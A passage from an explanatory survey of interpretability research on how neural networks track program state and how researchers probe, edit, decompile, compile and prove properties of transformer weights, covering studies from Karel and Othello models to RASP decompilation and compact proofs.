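Jin and Rinard did this with a model trained on data they generated. Their robot programs are written in Karel, a teaching language, and run on 8 by 8 grids with obstacles and markers. They used only five of its commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program, but none of the grids in between.

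The model had 350 million parameters and was trained only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given new pairs of starting and final grids.

To find out whether the model tracks the robot along the way, an interpreter executes each command as the model writes it. This pairs every hidden state h with a program state p:

```
p(i)   =  execute(command i, p(i-1))
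α(p)   =  (position, direction, obstacle ahead or not)
probe  :  h(i)  →  α(p(i))
```

The model uses the hidden state h(i) to pick command i, so the probe has to predict where the robot will be after a command the model is about to write.

The function α keeps three facts about the program state and drops the rest, such as the markers. This is a form of abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that replaces exact states with simpler descriptions that are always true of them. For example, if we replace whole numbers with their signs, we can still work out that the product of two negative numbers is positive. In Karel, the direction determines where a move would lead, and the obstacle determines whether the robot moves. A probe that predicts all three facts after every command recovers a simplified version of the run, so its accuracy measures how much of that version the hidden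 states contain.

A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of the hidden state's values, averaged 63.2% over the three facts. A probe with one hidden layer averaged 79.1%, and one with two averaged 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely with the share of correct programs.

Memory of the training grids can't fully explain the scores. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model had never seen the result of a shorter one. The two-layer probe still predicted the robot's position correctly 93% of the time after the first command. Its accuracy fell to 63% by the eighth command, which is consistent with errors building up over a run.

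### Whether the probe runs the program

A probe is a trained network, so it might compute the robot's state itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden states. The hidden states could contain only the starting grids and the commands so far. Because the probe is trained on the right answers, it could learn to execute those commands. Its accuracy would then not show whether the model tracks the robot.

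Jin and Rinard answer this objection by changing what the commands mean, much as PLSemanticsBench does with operators, but only for the probe. The model, its programs and its hidden states stay the same. The interpreter reruns the programs with the new meanings, and a new probe learns to predict the new states from the old hidden states:

```
p'(i)      =  execute_altered(command i, p'(i-1))
new probe  :  h(i)  →  α(p'(i))
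```

If the hidden states contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the true ones. If they contain the robot's true state, the new probe first has to convert that state to fit the new meanings, so it should do worse.

One alteration swaps left and right turns. The other reassigns all five commands, so that, for example, "turn right" means move and "move" means turn left. Suppose a robot facing north runs "turn right, move". Normally it ends one square to the east, facing east. With the turns swapped, it ends one square to the west, facing west, which is easy to derive from the normal result. With all the commands reassigned, it moves one square north and then turns to face west, and the normal result is much less useful for working this out.

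| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did best with the true meanings, which is evidence that the model represents more than a list of commands. But the two-layer probe scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered, so a powerful probe can evidently compute many of the program states itself. The differences between the columns are therefore better evidence about the model than the scores.

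The largest differences may overstate the evidence. When all the commands are reassigned, four of the five turn the robot, up from two, so its direction may be harder to predict. The left–right swap avoids this problem, but it lowered the one-layer probe's score by only about two points.

The final grids in the prompt may also have helped, because they show where the robot ends up under the true meanings. In a further test, Jin and Rinard blanked out those grids and fed the model the commands. The one-layer probe then identified the robot's previous state with 79.8% accuracy under the true meanings, 79.5% with the turns swapped and 64.7% with everything reassigned. The effect of the swap almost disappeared. However, the model had never seen such prompts in training and may have handled them poorly.

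The experiment also covers only programs without loops or conditionals. Each command produces one new state, so the model never has to work out which line runs next, a task that was Code World Model's main difficulty on long runs. The two-layer probe also recovers states only approximately. If its errors on the three facts were independent, it would get all three right in about 56% of states, and it would get every state right in only about 3% of six-command runs. A step-by-step checker would then reject nearly all of these runs, even when the program was correct.

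### Editing the activations

Information that a probe can read may not affect the model's answer. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, adds that the network's later layers may be unable to decode information that a probe can. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the hidden state and let the network continue running.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) explains this by analogy with a debugger. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and resumes the first. If the first run now gives the second run's output, the variable controls the output. For the example loop, an experimenter would leave the text (1,5) unchanged and edit the activations that encode the 5 to encode a 7. If the network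 computes its answer from those activations, it should answer 8 instead of 6. A network has no named variables, and one value may be spread over hundreds of numbers, so researchers first have to find the part of the hidden state that encodes it.

In the best-known early example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves and written as lists of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. A nonlinear probe of its activations identified the contents of each square with a 1.7% error rate, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

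The group then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. If the network used its internal board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its predictions differed from those legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have seen in training.

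Linear probes had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%, so the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself, a suspicion that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, as the earlier linear probes had assumed. With the player and opponent labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong description of the state.

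Even a successful edit doesn't show that the network always relies on the edited information. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often determined the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may use a simpler method when the board is nearly full. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions at that stage, so it probably uses both methods.

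Other networks hardly use the information a probe can read from them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets such as ([{}]). Choosing the right closing bracket requires finding the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting that information from the hidden states didn't lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one. Further edits suggested that the nesting information helps direct the network's attention, so it may have a role that deleting it from one place doesn't reveal.

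### Right states without the steps between them

A network can also reach every correct state without following the program's steps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* by training models from Pythia and GPT-2, two older open families, to read up to 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects and give the objects' order after each one. Many other state-tracking problems reduce to the five-object version.

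An interpreter would apply the instructions one at a time. If a network did that across its layers, it would need a layer for each instruction. The group found no evidence of this. Many of the models instead appeared to combine neighbouring instructions, then combine the results:

```
layer 1:   (a1 a2)   (a3 a4)   (a5 a6)   (a7 a8)
layer 2:   (a1 a2 a3 a4)       (a5 a6 a7 a8)
layer 3:   (a1 a2 a3 a4 a5 a6 a7 a8)
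```

Three layers are enough for eight instructions, and seven for a hundred. The method works because how the instructions are grouped doesn't affect the result, just as (3 + 2) + 1 equals 3 + (2 + 1).

The other models first worked out whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the exact order in a similar way. They generally did worse on long sequences. Probes and edits supported these accounts, though Li and colleagues caution that the real computation is probably more complicated.

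If a probe on the last layer finds the correct program state after every instruction, each state will follow from the previous one under the rules of a small-step semantics. A checker that tests hidden states against those rules would therefore accept the sequence, even if the network hadn't computed any state from the one before it.

Models also seem to need help keeping such states correct over long runs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model on records of Python sessions, each with 64 commands that rearrange five objects. The less often the records printed the current order, the worse the model tracked it. This agrees with the evidence from Code World Model that writing out states helps. One recurrent network, a design that updates a running memory as it reads, learned the task perfectly and kept working on longer sessions.

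### Variables and their values

Programs also require a model to remember which value belongs to which variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer network from scratch on 17-line programs that assign numbers or other variables. A short version would be:

```
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w, which is 2. The full programs also contain irrelevant assignments, and the network gave the correct value for more than 99.9% of new programs.

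To trace the computation, the group copied each program and, in the copy, changed the number that determines the answer (here, the 2 in k = 2). They then moved hidden states from the copy's run into the original run. The places where this changed the answer showed that the number passed from line to line along the chain in successive layers. When the answer was on the program's first line, the network usually sent the number straight to the end instead. It had learned this shortcut early in training and kept it after learning the general method.

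The group also isolated 10 directions in the hidden state that encode numbers and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. Wu and colleagues concluded from their probes that the network tracks only what it needs to answer the question, not the value of every variable. A search for complete program states would therefore miss how this network runs its programs, even though its answers are nearly perfect.

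*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that language models follow stories using a mechanism much like pointers in a programming language. The model numbers the characters, objects and states in order of appearance and stores each state's number with the numbers of its character and object. When asked about a character and an object, the model looks up the state's number and uses it to retrieve the word for the answer. The study tests this proposal by checking whether the proposed variables match representations inside the network.

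A probe can read the right answer from a pretrained model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one (*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, 2026). Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models a list of names with a task assigned to each, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. In one test, the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 61% of the questions correctly. On the questions it got wrong, a probe found the right task 95% of the time, compared with 17% for picking one of the listed tasks at random.

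In a separate test, pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer late in training raised the model's accuracy from 32% to 75%. The same kind of edit slightly lowered accuracy early in training. The improvement shows that the edit can correct the model, but not that the model normally uses the same direction to choose its answer.

A model can answer wrongly even when the correct answer can be decoded from its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore argue that decoding the right answer from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the network lost it on the way to the output. Suppose a model always gives "no" a score of 0 and gives "yes" a score of −1 when yes is right and −2 when it is wrong. It always answers "no", but the correct answer can still be read from its score for "yes". The researchers trained one decoder on the final hidden states and another on the model's output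 scores, and detected no advantage for the hidden states on the fully trained model's errors. They acknowledge that some of the study's data and code are not yet public.

Probes had more trouble reading values that a program computes than values written in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran real Python functions and probed four code models for a variable's final value. When a model answered incorrectly, the probes did about as well as picking one of the values visible in the prompt. In another test, which moves objects between boxes, probes read a box's original contents far better than its current ones. Probes did recover computed values for Python programs designed so that the value never appeared in the text, but never more accurately than the model's own output scores. There is therefore still little evidence that pretrained models hold readable program states for ordinary code.

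Probes also go out of date. As an OLMo model was trained further on coding tasks, a probe trained at the start fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes retrained along the way fell only to 79%. Anyone using a probe to monitor a model would have to retest the probe after each update.

### Directions linked to correct reasoning

Some researchers probe for whether the reasoning is going well rather than for a particular state. In October 2026, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tested whether such a signal could also improve the reasoning, in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a small network (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the player can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. A bad move can make the target unreachable with the remaining numbers.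 The network writes out its search and marks each return to an earlier state.

Software can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable from each state, so the researchers didn't need anyone to judge the intermediate steps. They trained some probes to predict reachability and others to predict whether the final answer would be right. The final-answer probes did better than chance early in the search. By the end, they ranked a randomly chosen successful search above a randomly chosen failed one about 94% of the time.

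The group then pushed the activations in directions associated with success. They took these directions from the probes, from the average difference between correct and incorrect searches, and from a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of them reliably helped. The best edits to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, corrected five answers and spoiled three or four across 256 puzzles. Using the probe directions on all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent edits mainly spoiled more answers.

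The edits were strong enough to change the network's behaviour, including how long it searched and how often it backed up. They may have failed because a signal of success carries too little information to guide the search. Flipping a disc in the Othello network specifies a new board, which determines the legal moves, but making the puzzle network's activations look more like those of a successful search doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next. A more complex, nonlinear edit might still work, and a larger model might represent correctness differently.

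## Extracting a program from a model's weights

A probe can find a program state in a network's activations, but it doesn't show how the network gets from one state to the next. The weights encode how it does this, and several groups have tried to turn them into a program that people can read and run.

### A language that mirrors the network

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. For each token, a head assigns shares of attention to that token and the earlier ones, then uses those shares to take a weighted average of vectors computed from them. The second part, a small network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

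Ordinary programming languages are a poor match for transformers, which have no variables to overwrite and no loops that run until a condition fails. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds a value for every position in the text, and each operation acts on all positions at once.

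Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a version called D-RASP:

| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| token, pos | Give the token and the position number at each place | Input |
| select | Scores every pair of positions | Attention head, deciding where to look |
| aggregate | Turns the scores into shares and averages a variable | Attention head, collecting information |
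| element_wise_op | Applies a function at each position separately | MLP |
| project | Gives every possible next token a score | Output |

The variable "token" is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is present, and "pos" does the same for positions. If q and k are two variables and A is a matrix, attention from position i to position j works like this:

```
select:     score(i, j)  =  q(i)ᵀ A k(j)
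aggregate:  share(i, j)  =  exp(score(i, j)) / total of exp(score(i, j')) for all j' ≤ i
            result(i)    =  total of share(i, j) × v(j) for all j ≤ i
```

If A has a large number along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, almost all the attention goes to positions where k matches q. Without any scores, every position gets an equal share and "aggregate" returns a plain average.

### Rewriting a network as a program

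Huang and colleagues start by rewriting the network exactly. The vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token part and a position part, y = E·token + P·pos, where E and P are learned matrices. An attention head scores a pair of positions with two more learned matrices, Q and K. Multiplying out the sum gives four terms:

```
y(i)ᵀ QᵀK y(j)  =  token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j)  +  token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)
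                +  pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(j)    +  pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)
```

Each term is one "select" line, and the product in brackets is its matrix A. The computation is unchanged, but it is easier to read because the rows and columns of EᵀQᵀKE are tokens, whereas the vector y may hold 256 numbers that mean nothing individually. The entry in row "b" and column "a" measures how strongly a "b" attends to an earlier "a". The same expansion works for every later layer. The program includes each MLP as an unexplained function, so it can be exact without being fully understandable.

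Layer normalisation complicates the extraction. Before each part of a layer, a transformer subtracts the vector's average and divides by its standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the token part and the position part can't be separated. The method therefore needs a network in which a constant factor can replace this division. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement changes nothing, a D-RASP program computes the same function as the network. In practice the replacement is approximate. They train the constants and test how often the network's output stays the same.

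### From 16 million lines to three

One of their tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. They trained one network with a single layer of four attention heads and another with four such layers. The exact program has 56 lines for the first network and 16,201,616 for the second. We can reproduce the larger figure by counting lines layer by layer:

| Layer | Variables going in | "Select" lines | "Aggregate" lines | MLP lines | Variables coming out |
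|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Nearly all the lines are "select" lines, because every head needs one for each pair of variables. The number of variables grows tenfold per layer, because each of the four heads adds a new version of every variable and the MLP step then doubles the total. The output adds 20,000 "project" lines and two other lines.

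Most of these lines have no noticeable effect on the answer. To find the ones that do, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to keep the predictions close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. They do this in stages, first removing whole groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program.

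They then try to replace the remaining learned parts with named ones from a library. For a matrix, the library includes "k==q", which selects a matching token, and "k==q-1", which selects the previous position. For an MLP, it includes a function that sets the largest entry of a list to 1 and the rest to 0. If nothing in the library fits, they simplify a matrix to a few whole numbers where they can, or inspect an MLP's behaviour on sample inputs.

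For the most frequent letter, both networks shrank to the same three lines, which amount to:

```
a1          =  aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1     =  project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction  =  softmax(logits1)
```

For the string b a b c b, ignoring the start and end markers, the first line averages the token lists equally, which gives a = 1/5, b = 3/5 and c = 1/5. The second line uses each letter's share as its score, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, with b's the highest.

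The program for copying a string such as 7 3 9 has six lines. The first attention step labels each token with the one before it, so 3 gets the label 7 and 9 gets the label 3. After the network has written 7, the second attention step finds the token labelled 7, which is 3, and outputs it. This mechanism is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in real language models. It works only if no token repeats, because in a string such as 7 3 7 9, both 3 and 9 would carry the label 7.

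Another program decides which brackets may come next in a sequence nested at most four deep. Its first line is the same plain average, which yields shares instead of counts. Every sequence has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share represents a count of one. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share, and the sequence may end if the two bracket shares are equal.

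### Which networks the method can handle

The group trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network counts as generalising to longer inputs if it is right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. Decompilation counts as a success if the program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of test inputs, a measure called match accuracy.

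The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying. For each of eight tasks, at least one network generalised, and the method extracted a program from one that did. The method failed on the other three: adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones.

The group also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. In these tasks, the network has to list every symbol that may come next. Networks generalised on 14 of the languages. Decompilation succeeded on nine of those 14 and on none of the three where networks did not generalise.

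Decompilation failed for five of the networks that generalised, in each case because of layer normalisation. All five were 100% accurate on the longest inputs. One was the network for brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Failure to extract a program is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple method.

These results fit an existing conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. They suggest that such networks often succeed because they have learned a program of this kind. The link is looser than the main results imply, though. When the group trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, it got these results:

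| Task | Networks that generalised | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of tokens repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
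| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Decompilation worked on at least three networks that did not generalise and failed on at least three that did. Networks trained separately on the same task often yielded the same program (last column), which is encouraging. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten networks, but all ten decompiled to the same program.

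The researchers also took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to extract programs that had to match the networks only on short inputs. The first stage of the method, with layer normalisation made linear, now worked for three networks. It still failed almost completely for the other three, so a network can be highly accurate on the inputs it was trained for without containing a program that this method can find.

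### What 90% agreement leaves open

A match accuracy of 90% allows the program to differ from the network on one input in ten. Even perfect agreement in testing would not prove that the two are equivalent. If a program matched the network on 1,000 random inputs, we could be fairly confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. But there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of 150 bits, and random sampling would almost never produce the one made up entirely of ones, so the test could miss a disagreement on that string. A guarantee for every input requires a proof about the network itself.

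The three-line program for the most frequent letter probably differs from one of its networks, the single-layer one. That network was right on 98.4% of the longest strings, whereas the program always picks the most frequent letter unless there is a tie. The program describes the method the network mostly follows but leaves out any errors the network made on strings without a tie, and those errors may be what a safety researcher most wants to know about.

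Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" when it reaches 90% match accuracy. This standard is weaker than causal faithfulness as defined at the start, but meeting it is still useful evidence because they derive the program from the network's own heads and matrices instead of fitting it only to inputs and outputs. Pruning shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the answers, but if a network uses two methods side by side, as the Othello network seemed to do late in a game, pruning could keep one and discard the other.

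The networks were also small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. They used an older way of encoding positions that most current language models have dropped. The group doubts that a whole language model amounts to a short RASP program, because its training data is so varied. A model may contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are the best evidence for that so far.

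### Training a network to be readable

If an ordinary network is hard to decompile, developers can instead train one whose parts are easy to translate into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that convert directly into programs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues extend the idea to arithmetic in *Weights to Code* (2026), using a design called the Discrete Transformer.

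In a normal transformer, each layer adds its output to the same vector, so different pieces of information overlap. The Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers, and each layer appends new ones without changing the old. An attention head can only copy one number from one position. Each MLP is split into tiny networks that take two numbers and return one. Early in training, each choice of what to copy or combine is a mixture of all the options. Lowering the temperature from 10 to 0.1 gradually forces each choice to a single option.

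To extract the program, software tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. A search program looks for a formula that fits each tiny network's inputs and outputs. The software then works backwards from the answer, substituting these descriptions until the answer is expressed only in terms of the original inputs.

One task asks whether the current bit x differs from the previous bit y. The extracted code contains these two lines, with rounded coefficients and with copies of the previous bit written as y:

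```
V3      =  3.57 × (y - 0.41) × (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output  =  -0.56 × V3 + 0.17 × x + 0.17 × y
```

This multiplies out to about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which is very close to x + y − 2xy. That formula gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Simplifying the first expression to the second relies on someone recognising that 0.99 was meant to be 1.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. On the other four, they scored 99% for adding binary numbers, 98% for balanced brackets, 67% for div_3 and 2% for a physics task, "magnetic". MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, was fully accurate on 21 of the same tasks but can't handle fractional values. The Discrete Transformer can handle them, with small errors on five such tasks. These accuracy figures compare the programs' outputs with the right answers, while match accuracy compares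 them with the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express.

A physics task about a spring shows why matching outputs can't identify a program. The network normally learned the first of these rules. When the researchers hid the two previous outputs from it, it learned the second:

```
y(t)  =  y(t-1) - y(t-2) + x(t)
y(t)  =  -y(t-3) + x(t) + x(t-1)
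```

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two produce the same numbers when given suitable starting values. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which rule a network was using. In the Discrete Transformer, they could tell by inspecting its separate parts.

This readability limits what the network can do. Because each part combines so few numbers, a task that draws on the whole input may need more layers as the input gets longer. All the experiments used small models, and nobody has shown that such a design can learn language well.

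### Programs for single attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) explains existing language models one attention head at a time. The study covered all 1,664 heads of four models, the largest of which, Llama 3B, has about 3 billion parameters. For each head, the researchers recorded how it divides its attention in simple children's stories. They gave a summary of these patterns to a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The language model could revise its function once, after seeing where the predictions were best and worst. Producing all the functions cost about $150.

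The score for a function is the overlap between its predicted shares and the real ones:

overlap = total of the smaller share in each pair / total of the larger share in each pair

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first word and 0.2 to the current one, and the function predicts 1 and 0. The smaller values for each word add up to 0.8 and the larger values to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. A function that captures the general pattern can therefore score fairly high even when it puts a fifth of the attention in the wrong place.

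The average overlap was 0.79 for Llama 3B when using the best function from the library for each head. The study gives two averages for each of the smaller models, 0.61 and 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.67 and 0.74 for TinyLlama. The average overlap was lower for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best function was written for a different head, which suggests that many heads follow a few common patterns. The most common pattern in GPT-2's early layers is to attend mainly to the first token.

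The researchers then ran three of the models with functions in place of some heads' attention patterns, starting with the heads that had the best overlap. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Functions of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the patterns matter. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing up to 30% to 40% of the heads didn't significantly lower accuracy.

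Hayes and colleagues conclude that their functions almost completely capture the role of that many heads, but their own comparison with deleting the heads gives reason to doubt this. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads was about as harmless as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a head does almost nothing, any harmless substitute will seem to explain it. The perplexity results are better evidence, because replacing heads with functions did less damage than deleting them at every level in GPT-2 and Llama 3B, though in TinyLlama this was true only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

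The functions also predict only where a head attends. The model's learned weights still determine what information the head collects there, and the MLPs are unchanged. Some functions use a grammar parser to find, say, the verb of a sentence, but the real head has no parser and works from the hidden states of the layer below. A function can therefore reproduce a head's attention pattern without describing how the head computes it.

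### Putting a program into the weights

Other work goes in the opposite direction, starting with a program and calculating weights that carry it out. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. Tracr let researchers test their tools on networks whose method they already knew. Several groups then built decompilers for these networks, but the decompilers may not work as well on networks trained in the usual way.

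*ALTA*, a later language and compiler, adds loops. Its programs can add numbers and tell odd from even for inputs of any length. The networks that Huang and colleagues trained failed on both tasks when the inputs were long. Suitable weights can therefore exist even if training doesn't produce them.

In March 2026, Christos Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta announced a much larger example in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post in the company's *Field Notes*. Their transformer contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language whose standard includes a complete formal semantics. Compilers can translate C programs into WebAssembly, so the transformer can run those too, for millions of steps. It has seven layers, hidden states of 36 numbers, and 18 attention heads per layer, each working with two numbers.

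The transformer receives the program as tokens and writes out the run as more tokens. For 3 + 5, a simplified version looks like this:

```
program                  trace
put 3 on the stack       03        stack grows by 1
put 5 on the stack       05        stack grows by 1
add the top two          08        stack shrinks by 1
output the result        out(08)
                         halt
```

A transformer can't change what it has already written, so it has to compute the current state from earlier tokens. One kind of attention head computes running totals. Attending equally to all earlier tokens gives an average, as in the program for the most frequent letter, and multiplying that average by the number of tokens gives a total. For example, changes in stack size of +1, +1 and −1 add up to 1, so one number is left on the stack.

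Another kind of head looks up a stored value by its address. The head represents address j as the pair (2j, −j²) and searches for address i with the pair (i, 1). Multiplying the pairs gives this score:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. In a search for address 3, for example, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Because each pair is a point on a plane, software can find the highest score with a geometric shortcut instead of checking every earlier token. The time per lookup grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. Percepta reports generating more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solving a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

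The post says at one point that the model "learns" the interpreter, but it also says that Percepta's software generated the weights. The company's public code, which Percepta describes as compiling programs directly into transformer weights, supports the second account. *Loom* (2026) takes a similar approach with a different design, in which the weights stay the same for every program.

### Why compiled weights have a known meaning

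Every network, compiled or trained, is a precisely defined calculation. What a trained network lacks is a known correspondence between its numbers and the variables of some program. A compiler's designers decide in advance which numbers in the hidden state represent which variables, and they choose the weights to fit. They can therefore write down a function, here called "decode", that recovers the program state from what the network holds after each step, and they can check this equation for every instruction:

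decode(network after the step) = execute(instruction, decode(network before the step))

If the model executes each instruction correctly in every state, a correct start guarantees a correct run of any length. Percepta similarly promises that if the compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's run of it will be too. This depends on Percepta's compiler matching the WebAssembly standard and on the arithmetic being precise enough. 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216 (4,096 squared), so the lookup scheme above could confuse neighbouring addresses beyond about 4,096 unless the software used higher precision.

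Training on examples rewards correct outputs but doesn't determine how the network computes them. Two networks can represent the same variable in different places, or follow different rules that give the same answers, as with the spring. Researchers therefore have to infer "decode" after training, by training a probe or by pruning and testing, and they can get it wrong. Similarly, if compiled weights are trained further, the designers' original equation may no longer hold.

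We also know what compiled weights mean only in terms of the program that someone compiled into them. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) is unusual because the program it compiles is itself a trained language model. Even if the compiler copies that model's behaviour exactly, we understand the original model's learned weights no better than before.

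## Proving statements about the trained network

Match accuracy describes only the tested inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a stated set. A trained network is an executable definition of what it computes, so software could in principle run it on every input in a finite set and count the correct answers. The record of those runs would prove the network's accuracy on that set.

The difficulty is the number of inputs to run. A network that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, a manageable number. With five tokens there are about 1.1 billion, and with ten there are about 10¹⁸. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, closer to that of a language model, allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

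*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing how a network works can replace most of these runs.

### A network that picks the largest number

The networks are small transformers trained to read K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The main experiments used four numbers and 151 networks, each trained from a different random seed. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. When run on every possible input, the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

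Multiplying out the weights, much as in decompiling to D-RASP, turns such a network into five tables holding 12,800 numbers in total:

| Table | Size | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| attend | 64 × 64 | How strongly the last number attends to each number |
| attend_place | 64 × 4 | How strongly it attends to each position |
| copy | 64 × 64 | How attending to a number changes each answer's score |
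| place | 4 × 64 | How attending to a position changes each answer's score |
| direct | 64 × 64 | How the last number affects each answer's score by itself |

If t(i) is the number at position i, the score for a possible answer a is:

```
score(a)  =  direct(last number, a)
             + total over i of share(i) × (copy(t(i), a) + place(i, a))
```

The attention tables determine how much attention each number receives. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to. Position has little effect, and deleting the attend_place table left average accuracy almost unchanged. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but fewer than 0.02% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers.

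The theorem to prove is that the network's average accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. The first part of the proof shows that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the true accuracy. The second part runs that calculation on one particular network to get b. If the researchers misunderstand how a network works, they get a low b instead of a false theorem. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

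### One proof, step by step

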